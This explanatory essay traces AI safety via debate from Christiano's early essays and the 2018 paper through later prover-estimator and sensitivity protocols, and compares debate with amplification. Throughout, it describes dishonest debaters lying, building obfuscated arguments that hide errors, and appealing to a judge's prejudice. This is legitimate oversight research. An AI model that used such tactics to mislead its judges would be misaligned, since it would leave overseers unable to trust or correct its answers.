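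The 2023 work also reduces the honest debater's workload. The original debate proof gave both debaters unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues objected that an honest debater might need to simulate exponentially many steps. Refereed delegation avoids this problem because the honest server only has to run the client's program and keep records. In the new protocols, the honest debater can win with a reasonable amount of work even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. For a computation of *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly as *T* log *T*. Limiting the honest debater's work restricts the protocols to problems whose solution a person could in principle have checked by careful and perhaps very long analysis.

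Even when the verdict is correct, a debater has more freedom than a server, because the program determines every state that an honest server reports, while an honest debater chooses which true things to say. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe and picks evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, though nobody asked the judge to decide whether maintenance was neglected.

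### The references in the 2018 paper

The October 2018 version of *AI safety via debate* cites none of this research on refereed games or delegation. Irving and colleagues take the complexity result behind their theorem from Michael Sipser's textbook *Introduction to the Theory of Computation* and cite no earlier source for the halving search. The references don't show whether they knew of the older work. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras discusses Feige and Kilian's competing provers as earlier work.

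Irving and colleagues mention courts only as an analogy and cite no research on trials. They note that experts in a trial explain technical matters to judges or juries who know nothing about them, and suggest that a better understanding of when legal arguments reach the truth would help in designing debates. A court is in some ways closer to debate than a pair of servers is, because its disputes often end in someone's judgement. But a lawyer has to argue for the client's side, whereas both debaters may argue for the same answer.

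## What the 2018 paper proposed and what was new in it

Irving, Christiano and Amodei turned the idea of rival arguers into a game with fixed rules, which developers could use to train AI systems.

### The game

The basic version has five steps.

1. Both agents see the same question.
2. Each agent states its answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
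4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent wins.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning.

The judge needs an instruction in ordinary language, and Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." An agent that says only true but trivial things should therefore lose to one that is both right and informative.

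The debates take place during training, and afterwards the system can give its answer without debating. In their 2023 protocols, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still use the opponent after training, but without a human judge, and trust an answer unless the opponent points out a flaw.

The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, an agent that lies will usually lose to an opponent that exposes it, and training will push both agents towards honesty. Irving and colleagues hope that at equilibrium both agents will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that ordinary training methods can get close to this equilibrium, and that the resulting agents will be about as capable as agents trained without safety measures.

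"AI safety via debate" treats its central claim as an empirical question whose answer may vary with the judge and the subject. Training could also go wrong even if the claim is true. Both agents might become honest and then forget how to expose lies because they have none to practise on. One of them could then go back to lying and win for a while.

### One line of argument for a whole tree

The holiday debate has only four statements. Alice proposes Alaska, Bob proposes Bali, Alice raises the passport and Bob answers with the expedited service. This leaves out almost everything else relevant to the choice, such as Bali's beaches, Alaska's mild summers and the time of year. If ten replies were possible at every turn, the traveller would hear one of 10,000 possible debates.

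The traveller can still learn from the debate, because each agent chooses the reply most likely to win. If Alice had a better objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it. When Alice has no answer to the point about expedited passport service, the traveller can infer that her other objections would have failed too. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go. The best opening move depends on every possible continuation, but an amateur who watches two strong players finish a game can count the score, and the result is evidence about the opening.

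How reliable the inference is depends on how good the players are. If Bob had not known about the expedited service, Alaska would have won, and the traveller would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

It also requires the agents to stick to their arguments. If Alice responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she should lose, even if Hawaii is the best choice, because she would have admitted that Bali beats Alaska. Irving and colleagues accept that this would be an odd rule for people, who learn from each other as they argue, but they are interested in the end of training, when both agents should already know their best arguments.

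An agent can win by refuting a single point, even if its opponent made several. Judges may find this hard to accept. Suppose Bob makes one moving point and one weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading. The judge might still side with Bob because of the moving point, and Irving and colleagues think the judge may need explicit instructions not to.

### What a limited judge could decide

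Irving and colleagues prove that a judge with little computing power could use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a modest amount of memory. Every such problem can be restated as whether one agent, Alice, can choose a series of statements that passes a quick final check, however the other agent, Bob, replies to each one. The judge only has to do the check. If both agents play perfectly, the one with the right answer wins. The theorem was new as a result about training AI systems, but the mathematics was not. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, trace the idea of powerful provers convincing a weak verifier to work by Chandra and colleagues from 1981.

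One example is counting the primes up to some large number. It takes little time to test whether one number is prime, but there may be too many to test. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many are in each half, and claims 15 up to 50 and 11 above 50. Bob knows that there are only 10 above 50, so he challenges that half and Alice has to divide it again. After seven divisions she may be left claiming that 99 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 9 × 11. The judge only has to add pairs of counts and test one number. For numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, about 100 divisions would be enough.

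Christiano's argument about the trees of North America narrows in the same way, but to a hill instead of a number. In his argument, a dishonest Bob should foresee the outcome and refuse to bet, whereas the agents in the 2018 game play out the dispute and learn through training how it ends.

Both examples assume that the honest side knows which part is false. This holds in the theorem because the agents have unlimited computing power. A real AI system might know that Alice's total is wrong without knowing which half contains the error, and this turned out to be a serious weakness.

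### Testing the claim

Irving and colleagues ran one experiment, using handwritten digits from the MNIST image collection. Two agents, one honest and one lying, could see the digit and took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier. The classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% with six random pixels to 88.9% with six chosen by the agents, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents chose pixels by search, with full access to the classifier, so the experiment showed that honesty had an advantage in this game but did not show that agents would discover that advantage through training.

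The experiment also somewhat supports the rule against switching arguments. In the main version, the liar had to name one false digit at the start. When the liar could win with any wrong digit, the honest agent's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, argue about which it is and may each reveal one pixel to a judge who can't see the picture. If Alice honestly points to the cat's green eye, Bob might call it a blade of grass in front of a dog. Alice can reply that grass would also be green just above or below that spot. Bob has to keep inventing details until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice then reveals. In informal games, the honest debater usually won.

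The debaters in these games are no cleverer than the judge, but they can see something she can't. Irving and colleagues used this advantage to stand in for superior intelligence, since AI systems that outperformed people were rare in 2018. Many later experiments did the same. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, conclude that debate has improved judges' accuracy when the debaters have information the judge lacks, but so far not when they have little or no such advantage. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), earlier tests with weak judges and strong debaters in mathematics, coding and logic found smaller gains over a single adviser. The evidence is therefore strongest for debate as a way to bring out hidden facts. Supervising a more intelligent system is a different task, because the judge may be unable to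 follow the reasoning even when she has all the facts.

Irving and colleagues also worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. They suggested using several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, or teaching people to judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested whether debate could lead judges to the truth despite their prior beliefs. Debate helped the 507 human participants. Weaker language models gained much less in most settings, and debate sometimes made them less accurate.

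### Compared with the earlier essays

The table compares the 2018 game with Christiano's earlier essays on arguments. "Optional" marks variants that Irving and colleagues discuss but leave out of the basic game.

| Element | Earlier essays | 2018 game |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Arguers pay the judge when they disagree; teams A and B earn separate rewards | One agent's gain is the other's loss |
| Sides | Arguers mostly have a fixed position or role | Each agent chooses its answer, and both may choose the same one |
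| Learning | No account of how the arguers learn to argue | Self-play |
| Judge | A person | A person, and a model that predicts her verdicts |
| Why truth should win | A hope that good plans will survive criticism | A claim that researchers can test |
| Theoretical reach | An informal estimate of the time saved | A theorem covering PSPACE |
| Experiments | An invitation to try the wagers | One image experiment, informal games and a list of further tests |
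| Access to the other side's thinking | Two teams of machines might share a mental state | Agents see each other's activations (optional) |
| Narrowing the dispute | Down to one hill | Down to one number, pixel or fact |
| Fresh agents | A new team after a defeated plan | A new pair of agents at each step (optional) |
| Odds | Bets on every disputed claim | Stated levels of confidence (optional) |
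| Limit on the argument | A budget of points | A maximum number of statements |
| Ties | The employer may drop a plan and pay nobody | The judge picks a winner |
| Strength of the critic | Stronger than the proposer | Equal to its opponent |

The change in rewards has the widest effects. Under the 2014 wagers, both arguers have a reason to settle in private, even on something false. The 2018 game is zero-sum, so no private deal can benefit both agents, and if both give the same false answer, either can gain by exposing it. Christiano had already suggested a game between two learners with opposed rewards, but had not said what they would do. In the 2018 paper, they debate, and the judge's verdict is their reward.

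Without private settlements, however, someone has to judge every debate. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the human judge's verdicts and letting it decide most debates. They credit this technique to 2017 work in which Christiano and others trained AI systems on human preferences. Christiano's approval-directed agents also relied on predictions of what an overseer would think, but using such predictions to judge arguments was new. Irving and colleagues argue that the predictor can be weaker than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. The poor results with weaker AI judges give some reason to doubt this. A predictor trained on thousands of human verdicts might do better than a general language model asked to judge, but it would have to learn how people change their minds.

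The freedom to choose a side solves a problem with Christiano's two teams. In *Adversarial collaboration*, team B earns its reward only by turning the employer against a plan, so it has a reason to attack sound plans as well as bad ones. In debate, an agent faced with a correct answer can give the same answer and try to explain it better. Irving and colleagues add that nobody has to reward an agent for fooling the judge, though in their experiment they assigned one agent to lie. They reasoned that if an honest player can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and agents that play well enough will adopt it.

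Two of Christiano's ideas reappear with a different purpose or a new detail. One is to give the critic access to the other side's thinking. Irving and colleagues expect shared activations to make intentional lies trivial to discover, though perhaps still hard to refute. They add that an agent should treat its opponent's activations as fixed, because otherwise training might teach one agent to think in ways that disrupt the other.

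The other idea, fresh agents, was Christiano's way to stop team A from benefiting from its own defeat. The 2018 variant uses a new pair of agents at each step, so a later Alice has no reason to defend an earlier Alice's lie. The judge then has to decide who won each exchange, which can be harder than deciding who won the whole debate. Similarly, an amateur can see who won a game of Go without knowing which moves were mistakes.

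### What the 2018 game left out

The odds in Christiano's scheme saved Judy time and also made bluffing risky, because an arguer who claimed to be 99% certain had to risk a large stake. In the 2018 game, an agent that is behind has nothing to lose by trying a misleading argument, since it gets the same reward for a narrow defeat as for a heavy one. Irving and colleagues compare this to a losing Go player who starts a large fight, which lowers the expected score but raises the chance of winning. They suggest that the judge could give Alice any score between −1 and 1 and give Bob the opposite, so that a reckless move would lose points on average. They don't know how to get people to give such scores reliably.

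They also recognise that a single path is a poor way to settle an argument that combines many weak pieces of evidence. Bob could attack the weakest piece and win, even if the whole argument is sound. They propose making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated it. This is as close as the paper comes to the wagers, but it includes no stakes and no rule for turning stated confidence into a reward. The judge decides when a claim was overconfident.

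Christiano's employer could declare a tie when a criticism seemed manipulative or too subtle to explain. The judge in the 2018 paper always picks a winner, but she can reward an agent for admitting ignorance if the agent shows that its ignorance is justified. Suppose two agents have 100 statements in which to debate who wins a long board game under perfect play. Alice can say that the question is too hard to settle in that time. They then play the game, and Bob tries to win quickly while Alice tries to hold out. If Bob hasn't won after 100 moves, Alice has proved her point. Irving and colleagues warn that debate would be useless if the best strategy were always to say that nobody can be sure.

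Irving and colleagues gave up the stronger critic to use self-play, in which both debaters use the same network and so have the same abilities. An equal critic may miss a hidden flaw, and they accept that if Alice were much stronger than Bob, she might tell lies that he could not refute.

The paper's October 2018 reference list includes none of Christiano's essays from 2014 to 2016. It cites his 2017 work on human preferences and his paper on amplification, the method Irving and colleagues were trying to understand better when they came up with debate. As Christiano was a co-author, the earlier ideas could easily have reached the paper through him without a citation, but the reference list doesn't show whether they did.

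### Probabilities return

In the 2018 game, a dishonest debater can divide a question into parts so that both debaters know one part is false but neither can find it. A stronger critic would not always solve this weakness.

Suppose Alice claims a very large number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can only guess which. When he picks a range, Alice divides it again, and he has to guess again. He will almost certainly challenge a true claim and lose the debate. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and the problem had appeared in experiments with human debaters by 2020.

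Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, avoid this problem by giving the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, instead of finding the false one. Alice says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right, and she chooses which subclaim to examine next. She wins points in proportion to the size of his error if she is right about its direction, and loses them if she is wrong. Bob's score is always the negative of hers.

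Until the last round, the game measures Bob's error by comparing his estimate for a claim with what his estimates for its parts imply. In the last round, a human judgement replaces his estimates. The rewards grow with each round, so that Bob loses more for an error found later.

In the simplest case, a true claim depends on two subclaims, and both must be true. Alice gets an opening reward of up to a quarter of a point, depending on how much Bob agrees with her. She can also earn up to half a point for inconsistency in his estimates and up to one point for a disagreement with the human. The table shows Alice's average score for three strategies Bob might use, assuming he treats the subclaims as independent.

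| Bob's estimate for the claim | His estimate for each subclaim | Opening reward | Inconsistency | Human check | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 90% | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 30% | 55% | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

In the second row, Bob doubts the claim but accepts its parts, which imply a probability of 81%, and Alice gains from the contradiction. In the third, he makes his estimates consistent by doubting the parts as well, but he loses even more from the human check, so he loses least by telling the truth.

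Alice gains nothing on average from an obfuscated argument, because she can't locate the error in it. Suppose she divides a false claim into ten subclaims, nine of them true, and neither debater can tell which one is false. Bob gives the claim a probability of 0% and each subclaim 90%, which is consistent if exactly one subclaim is false. Alice picks a subclaim and says that his estimate is too low. She has a nine in ten chance of gaining 0.1 and a one in ten chance of losing 0.9, so her average gain is zero.

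The drawback is that Bob can defeat some true arguments by giving slightly low probabilities to many subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts make only a small difference to the whole. They use a number, ρ, to measure how unstable an argument is. If two-thirds of studies support a drug and the question is whether a majority do, ρ is 4. An honest Alice who cannot find a stable argument loses, so the method would reject some true answers, but it would not accept false ones in their place.

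The expected score guaranteed to an honest Alice can also be very small. It is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where *d* is the number of levels. With a ρ of 4 and ten levels, that is about one four-millionth of a point, a very faint signal to train on when the last round is worth up to a whole point. The computation Bob needs also rises steeply with the number of subclaims at each step. One factor in the formula is 8 for a single subclaim and about a billion for ten. These are limits from a proof, and real systems might do much better. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, caused by how the preprint defined stability.

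### How close this is to the wagers

The new game and the wagers of 2014 both attach numbers to the disputed parts of an argument and send only a small piece of the dispute to a person. In both, a debater who gives bad numbers, for example by overstating a claim, risks losing points when someone checks them.

The differences are also large. In the wagers both arguers name odds, while in the 2025 game only Bob gives probabilities and Alice responds with a direction. Judy hears only some disputes, but every debate in the 2025 game ends with a human judgement, even if the debaters agree. Nobody in that game pays the judge or runs out of points. Judy raises the stakes to cover her time, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise them by a fixed factor at each level so that debaters gain nothing by lying.

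Alice and Bob's odds in 2014 predicted what Judy would conclude, while the estimator in the 2025 game tries to give the probability that a claim is true. But that game settles its smallest claims by asking a person, and its proofs assume the person's answers are correct, so a prejudice that everyone shares would lead both schemes to wrong answers.

Irving worked on both the 2018 and 2025 papers, and Christiano is not an author of the later one. In their review of related work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues discuss the 2018 game and older results on competing provers, but not the wagers. Similar bets could have arisen independently in the two schemes, since anyone who wants to punish overconfidence needs some way to set the penalty.

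By October 2026, some of the same researchers had found a way to do without probabilities. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice divides her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can then choose a part to examine or show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once.

The 2018 paper's example is a claim that most published papers support some assumption. If the claim is false and Alice says that two-thirds of the papers support the assumption, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. That is at least a quarter of the ones she counts as support, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her by checking one of those at random. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption, a single error could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules therefore let him object that the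 argument is too fragile.

In an argument with three levels, like the two-thirds majority example, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching Alice if she lies. About 290 debates would catch her with 99% probability. By comparison, a three-level argument in which each claim splits into 99 parts has 970,299 parts at the bottom. Honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does, while the 2025 guarantee holds only on average over many questions.

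Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking a person questions and seeing the answers, so the sensitivity rule is hard to avoid. An argument about the minimum wage that rests on a narrow balance of studies would fail under these rules, even if it were correct. That may be reasonable, since a judge's opinion of each study is uncertain, but debate would then be of little help on many close questions.

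### How little the judge has to read

Christiano measured an argument by how many minutes of Judy's time it took. The 2018 paper proposes saving the judge's time with short debates and a model that predicts her verdicts, but it does not calculate how much of a debate she has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) does this by counting the bits (zeros and ones) that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict.

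"AI safety via debate" describes a method called cross-examination, in which Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation. Bob either accepts her work or gives the location of one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the location, then checks Alice's result for that step against its two inputs. For a computation with about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits for the location and three more for the result and inputs. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one bit.

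For every problem that an efficient debate can settle, the number of bits the judge reads grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. She can't do much better than this. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, she has to read at least 20 bits, or at least about 17 if she checks bits at random. The method resembles the search for one wrong step in refereed games, except that Bob names the step at once instead of finding it through repeated questions.

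These are theoretical results about debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with realistic limits as an open problem, so the figure of 20 bits doesn't apply to obfuscated arguments, where Bob may have no idea which step is wrong. Reading a bit is also much easier than judging whether a study supports a conclusion. A person might need an hour to judge one step of a difficult argument, and the theorem limits only how many places she has to look.

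The paper shares the aim of the 2014 scheme but uses a different method. In the 2014 scheme, wagers let most disputes end without Judy, whereas in cross-examination the judge decides every debate but reads almost none of it. Cross-examination involves no bets and puts no price on the judge's time.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues list only seven references, and the wagers essay is not among them. They do cite a 2020 write-up by Beth Barnes and Christiano on progress in debate, which they use as a source for cross-examination. This citation documents Christiano's influence on their work, but only through his later research on debate.

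## How far debate depended on amplification

Debate could depend on amplification in more than one way. In amplification, a person splits a hard question among AI assistants, and the next AI trains on the combined answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei may have needed amplification to come up with debate, even if Christiano's earlier essays already contained most of its parts. Debate may also rest on the same assumptions about people as amplification, in which case evidence against one method would count against the other.

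### How Irving reached the idea

Irving and colleagues write that they "found debate while trying to better understand amplification". In a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving credited the idea to his thinking about amplification, many conversations with Christiano, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program.

He worried that amplification might waste a lot of effort by splitting up questions. If it made training much less efficient, it could not compete with unsafe methods. AlphaGo was encouraging because it also relied on a slow, deliberate search through possible moves and still became extremely strong.

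Irving had also been thinking of alignment as a chain of modules. At the start, an AI answers questions and people judge its answers. If the answers are hard to understand, developers could train an explainer. Its explanations might be hard to understand too, so developers would have to train another module to explain those, and so on. For a long time this seemed to Irving like "ridiculous epicycles", the extra circles that ancient astronomers kept adding to their models of the planets.

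AlphaGo's success suggested a way out, because it had just shown that machine learning could be very good at zero-sum games. The chain of modules becomes such a game if the explainer looks for flaws in the answer and the next module looks for flaws in the explainer's criticism, so that each gains when the one before it loses. Two agents can fill all the levels by taking turns, and Irving added that one language model can play both agents if its reward flips between turns.

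Irving's account also gives a clue to when the debate game began. He praised AlphaGo for searching during training, which gave the network better examples to learn from. The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 searched only while playing, and Christiano did not post *Capability amplification* until that October. AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, did search during training, so Irving probably had that version in mind. The paper mentions useful discussions at a retreat in January 2018, so the game may have taken shape within a few months of AlphaGo Zero's announcement.

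Christiano had already compared AlphaGo Zero's search to amplification in his post of October 2017. Irving also made use of its opponent.

Irving's chain of explanations never involves splitting a question into parts, as amplification does. He got the problem and the habit of thinking in levels from amplification, but the step that led him to the debate game came from AlphaGo.

In the May 2018 forum discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, Christiano recalled that his own reason for wanting debates in 2015 was that a debater could lead the judge to an error deep in a tree of questions. If one answer at the bottom of the 88,573-question tree described earlier is wrong, training that samples 1,000 questions at random has about a 1% chance of reaching it. A debater that knows where the error is can lead the judge to it in ten choices.

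The two recollections are compatible. Christiano could have wanted debates in 2015 without having worked out a game for self-play, and he doesn't say what form those debates would have taken. But if his memory is right, he had a use for debates about two years before AlphaGo Zero, and "found" describes Irving's experience better than his.

It is unclear whether Irving knew the 2014 essays on arguments. He did not mention any of them when he explained how he arrived at debate. He may have picked up their ideas in conversation with Christiano, or he may have reached a similar design through the chain of modules alone.

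### One line of work or two

The essays on arguments can reasonably be considered a separate origin of debate. They describe rival arguers, a judge who knows less than the arguers, a reward for finding faults and a way to narrow a dispute to one small point. Christiano wrote the wagers essay in 2014, about two years before his post on capability amplification, and *Adversarial collaboration* is probably at least as old. The essays are also about a different problem, how to get useful work from agents that may be trying to mislead the overseer, whereas the work that led to amplification was about how to make the overseer wiser.

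But Christiano always kept the two lines close together. His early roundup linked "effective debates" with approval-directed behaviour, and *Delegating to a mixed crowd* already contained the hope of amplifying helpful agents. In 2015 he already wanted debates in order to find errors in a tree of questions, and by October 2016 he saw judging arguments and splitting up questions as nearly the same problem. During the 2018 discussion, he also traced the idea of letting debaters see each other's activations to his own earlier writing.

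The essays on arguments therefore look like a separate set of ideas within one project. A reader who had never heard of amplification could have assembled most of the 2018 game from them. There is no evidence that anyone did, and the authors say that amplification led them to debate.

### Turning one method into the other

Irving and colleagues compare debate with amplification by dividing amplification into three modules. The Answerer answers questions, the Questioner proposes subquestions, and the Checker uses the replies to answer the original question. People do the questioning and checking at first, and the Questioner and Checker learn to imitate them to save human time.

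Debate also has three parts: two debaters and a judge. The Answerer resembles one debater, and the Checker resembles the model that predicts the judge's verdicts. The Questioner has no close match in debate, because it learns to ask what a person would ask, while a debater learns to ask whatever will defeat its opponent.

The paper proposes a change to each method that would bring it closer to the other. Developers could train amplification's Questioner as an adversary, rewarding it for helping the Checker find inconsistencies in the Answerer's work. In the earlier example of the trip to the coast, Hugh forgot about parking, and a Questioner that imitates him would forget it too. An adversarial Questioner would be rewarded for asking what parking costs, because the €75 reverses the conclusion.

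In the other direction, developers could train debaters partly on statements that people provide. Someone might write the objection about parking, and the debaters would learn from it before or while they practised against each other. This would make debate more like amplification, which learns from human examples.

Complexity theory gives another reason to expect similar results. PSPACE, the class of problems that debate can settle in theory, has two equivalent definitions, one based on games with a limited number of moves, as in debate, and the other on recursion to a limited depth, as in amplification.

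In the 2019 interview, Irving explained how one debate can stand in for a tree of questions. Suppose a question splits into subquestions X, Y and Z, and an AI answers each. Amplification is reliable if all three answers are correct. In debate, the opponent names the answer most likely to be false, say Y, and the debate continues only on that answer. If the answer to Y rests on further answers, the opponent picks the weakest of those. When strong debaters can't find a false answer anywhere, the judge has good reason to trust the whole tree, although she has seen only one path through it.

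This depends on the opponent knowing where the error is. The link fails for the obfuscated arguments described in the previous section, because a debater can know that the tree contains an error without knowing which branch to choose.

### Who asks, and what training rewards

The adjustments narrow the gap, but the basic versions of the two methods still require different things of people. Debate assumes that lying to a human judge is harder than arguing against the lie. Amplification assumes that lying is harder than asking a question that exposes the lie, and a person has to think of that question.

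Irving illustrated the difference with job applications. In a social science experiment, researchers sent employers pairs of CVs that were identical except for the name, and applicants with white-sounding names got more replies than those with black-sounding names. If people who don't want to be racist use amplification to assess a candidate, they may ask about education and experience and let a little prejudice into each answer, without anyone thinking to ask whether the name is affecting the result. In a debate, a debater can raise that question for them, which Irving considered "cognitively kind" to the people involved.

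Irving acknowledged that a debater could also win by appealing to the judge's prejudice. He proposed testing this with pairs of CVs that were identical except for the name. If a debater could use the name to make the judge reject one of the pair, the method would have failed.

Another difference is that amplification gives the system something to learn from at each step, while a basic debate gives a single verdict on the whole transcript. In the trip example, eight people answered eight questions, and each answer could serve as a training example. In a debate, an agent that makes seven good points and one bad one may lose, and the verdict alone doesn't identify which statement caused the loss.

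Yet Christiano's 2015 argument needs a single verdict on the whole debate, because an agent rewarded only for its next statement would have no reason to steer the discussion towards an error ten levels down. Irving and colleagues say that developers can adjust this feature of the reward in either method, so someone designing a hybrid would have to choose between clear feedback on each step and a debater that plans ahead.

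### Ten levels or two steps

The clearest remaining difference is depth. Suppose a traveller can compare any two holiday destinations but has 1,024 to choose from. Using amplification, she divides the list in half, asks an assistant for the best destination in each half, and compares the two winners. The assistants do the same with their halves. Reaching single destinations takes ten levels, and the full tree contains 1,023 comparisons.

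In a debate, Alice names one destination and Bob names another, and the traveller only has to compare those two. If Alice doesn't name the best destination, Bob can name a better one and win, so her safest choice is the best one. With about a million destinations, amplification needs 20 levels, while debate still needs two steps.

Depth matters partly because errors build up. If each comparison is right 99% of the time, the best destination has about a 90% chance of surviving all ten comparisons, whereas in the debate it has to win only one. A person who can pick the best of ten destinations at once would need only four levels, and Irving thought that people usually split a question into two to ten parts. A debater, by contrast, can choose from an enormous number of possible replies.

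Amplification can also save levels by starting with a cleverer question, such as how best to choose a holiday. Irving said that Christiano and Andreas Stuhlmüller, a researcher who was also studying how to split up questions, leaned towards this kind of reasoning about reasoning. Irving found it messy and preferred a debate that starts with Alaska and Bali. He thought people would judge better if a method required only the simplest reasoning that would work.

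Debate needs fewer levels because Bob has a harder job. He has to search 1,023 alternatives for one that beats Alice's, and he learns to do this in training, where the judge doesn't see it. If only one destination is better and Bob overlooks it, Alice wins with the wrong answer. For a holiday this hardly matters, since the second-best destination out of 1,024 is probably very good. Irving worried about a dispute over whether any black swans exist. If there is exactly one in the world and Bob can't find it, the judge will conclude there are none, which is completely wrong.

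The advantage also disappears for some simple statistical questions. If Alice and Bob disagree about the average height of everyone in the world, the basic method has them halve the population repeatedly until they reach one person, which takes 33 steps for about eight billion people. Irving's remedy was to have Alice state an average and the judge pick a person at random. Alice then loses points according to the square of the difference between her figure and that person's height. Her best strategy is to state the true average, so the question is settled in two steps. Irving thought it would be "super embarrassing" if an elaborate safety method could not answer such an easy question quickly. He had ideas but no solution for vaguer statistical judgements, such as a hunch, based on years of weather records, that it will rain tomorrow.

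Irving still used the contrast in a 2024 interview, *How can AIs know what we want if we don't even know?* (Greenberg 2024). His example was a claim that one paper is the best on a topic in psychology. To check it, a person would have to read all the others, but to refute it, a competing AI only has to produce a better one. If the AI tries and fails, the person has some evidence that the first answer was right.

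### The exchange of May 2018

When the paper appeared, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, wrote on the forum LessWrong that debate seemed about as difficult as amplification and faced many of the same problems. He asked which was likely to work better in practice.

Irving replied that it was too early to tell. In debate's favour, he cited its shallower arguments and the possibility that people may struggle to think of a revealing subquestion. In amplification's favour, he said that it seemed less adversarial, because the system learns to reproduce an overseer's answers instead of searching for whatever wins. But neither he nor Christiano wanted to rely on that difference. If amplification is safe only because of how developers train it, a perfectly optimised version might still behave badly.

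Christiano showed that imitation gives little protection. A person can split the task "solve X" into two more attempts at solving X, one random guess, and a comparison of all three results. If the attempts split in the same way for ten levels, the tree tries 1,023 random guesses and returns the one that looks best. This is trial and error, as in reinforcement learning, and it can find the same harmful answers that look good, even though every step consists of a system copying its overseer.

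He also thought that pure imitation would work badly for large, complicated outputs. It is often harder to copy an expert exactly than to do the expert's task. A robot that copies most of a movement for picking up a glass may still miss the glass. He therefore expected amplification to combine imitation with rewards, which would make it more like debate.

In the version of amplification Christiano described, the AI gives two answers, and a person picks the better one after asking the AI some subquestions. He called this very similar to debate, and said that the most important difference was how training rewards the replies to those subquestions. Suppose the two answers are to drive and to take the train, and the person asks what parking costs. In amplification, the system is rewarded as if parking had been the original question, so its reward for that reply doesn't depend on which answer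 wins. In debate, each reply supports one side. The agent arguing for the train benefits if parking seems expensive, and the judge relies on the opposing agent to correct any exaggeration.

Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point. Dai observed that even an honest, well-calibrated Alice will be too confident about some points and not confident enough about others. Bob can ignore the points she underrated and attack the one she overrated most, so an answer that rests on many weak pieces of evidence will tend to lose. Alice could defend herself by showing she had reasoned as well as her limited time allowed, but only if the judge knew what good reasoning looks like. Dai pointed out that amplification has a similar gap, because it needs a basic set of reasoning steps from which people can build everything else.

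Christiano was fairly optimistic that a new rule could fix this. He also suggested training models to predict how a debate on each subquestion would turn out, as in amplification. A judge could then consider many predicted results instead of relying on one path. The estimator in the 2025 game by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues similarly assigns a probability to each part of a claim.

### Debate without factored cognition

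Amplification rests on factored cognition, the idea that people can solve hard problems by dividing them into small tasks and giving each to someone who knows little about the rest. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (December 2020), Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, tried to justify debate without relying on factored cognition. He was unsure whether HCH, the unlimited tree of people consulting copies of themselves, would give good answers and whether debate would approximate HCH.

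Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that debate already needed less than amplification. He distinguished a strong form of factored cognition from a weak one. In the strong form, a person can split any question herself and combine the replies correctly. In the weak form, there is some way of splitting the question that she can check at every step, and she never accepts a wrong conclusion from correct parts.

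For example, someone who could never have found a long mathematical proof may still be able to check it line by line. Amplification needs the strong form, because the person has to split up the problem. Shah argued that debate needs only the weak form, provided the AI debaters are powerful enough to find the proof.

Hugh's mistake about parking is a counterexample to even the weak form, because all his figures were correct and he still reached the wrong conclusion. Debate can correct his mistake if the opponent mentions parking, and Demski based his case on such objections. He started from Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that if an outcome is terrible by human standards, it is always possible to explain to people why. Demski called such an explanation a defeater. An AI trained only to produce defeaters would learn to argue convincingly against anything, so he also assumed that every bad defeater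 has a defeater of its own.

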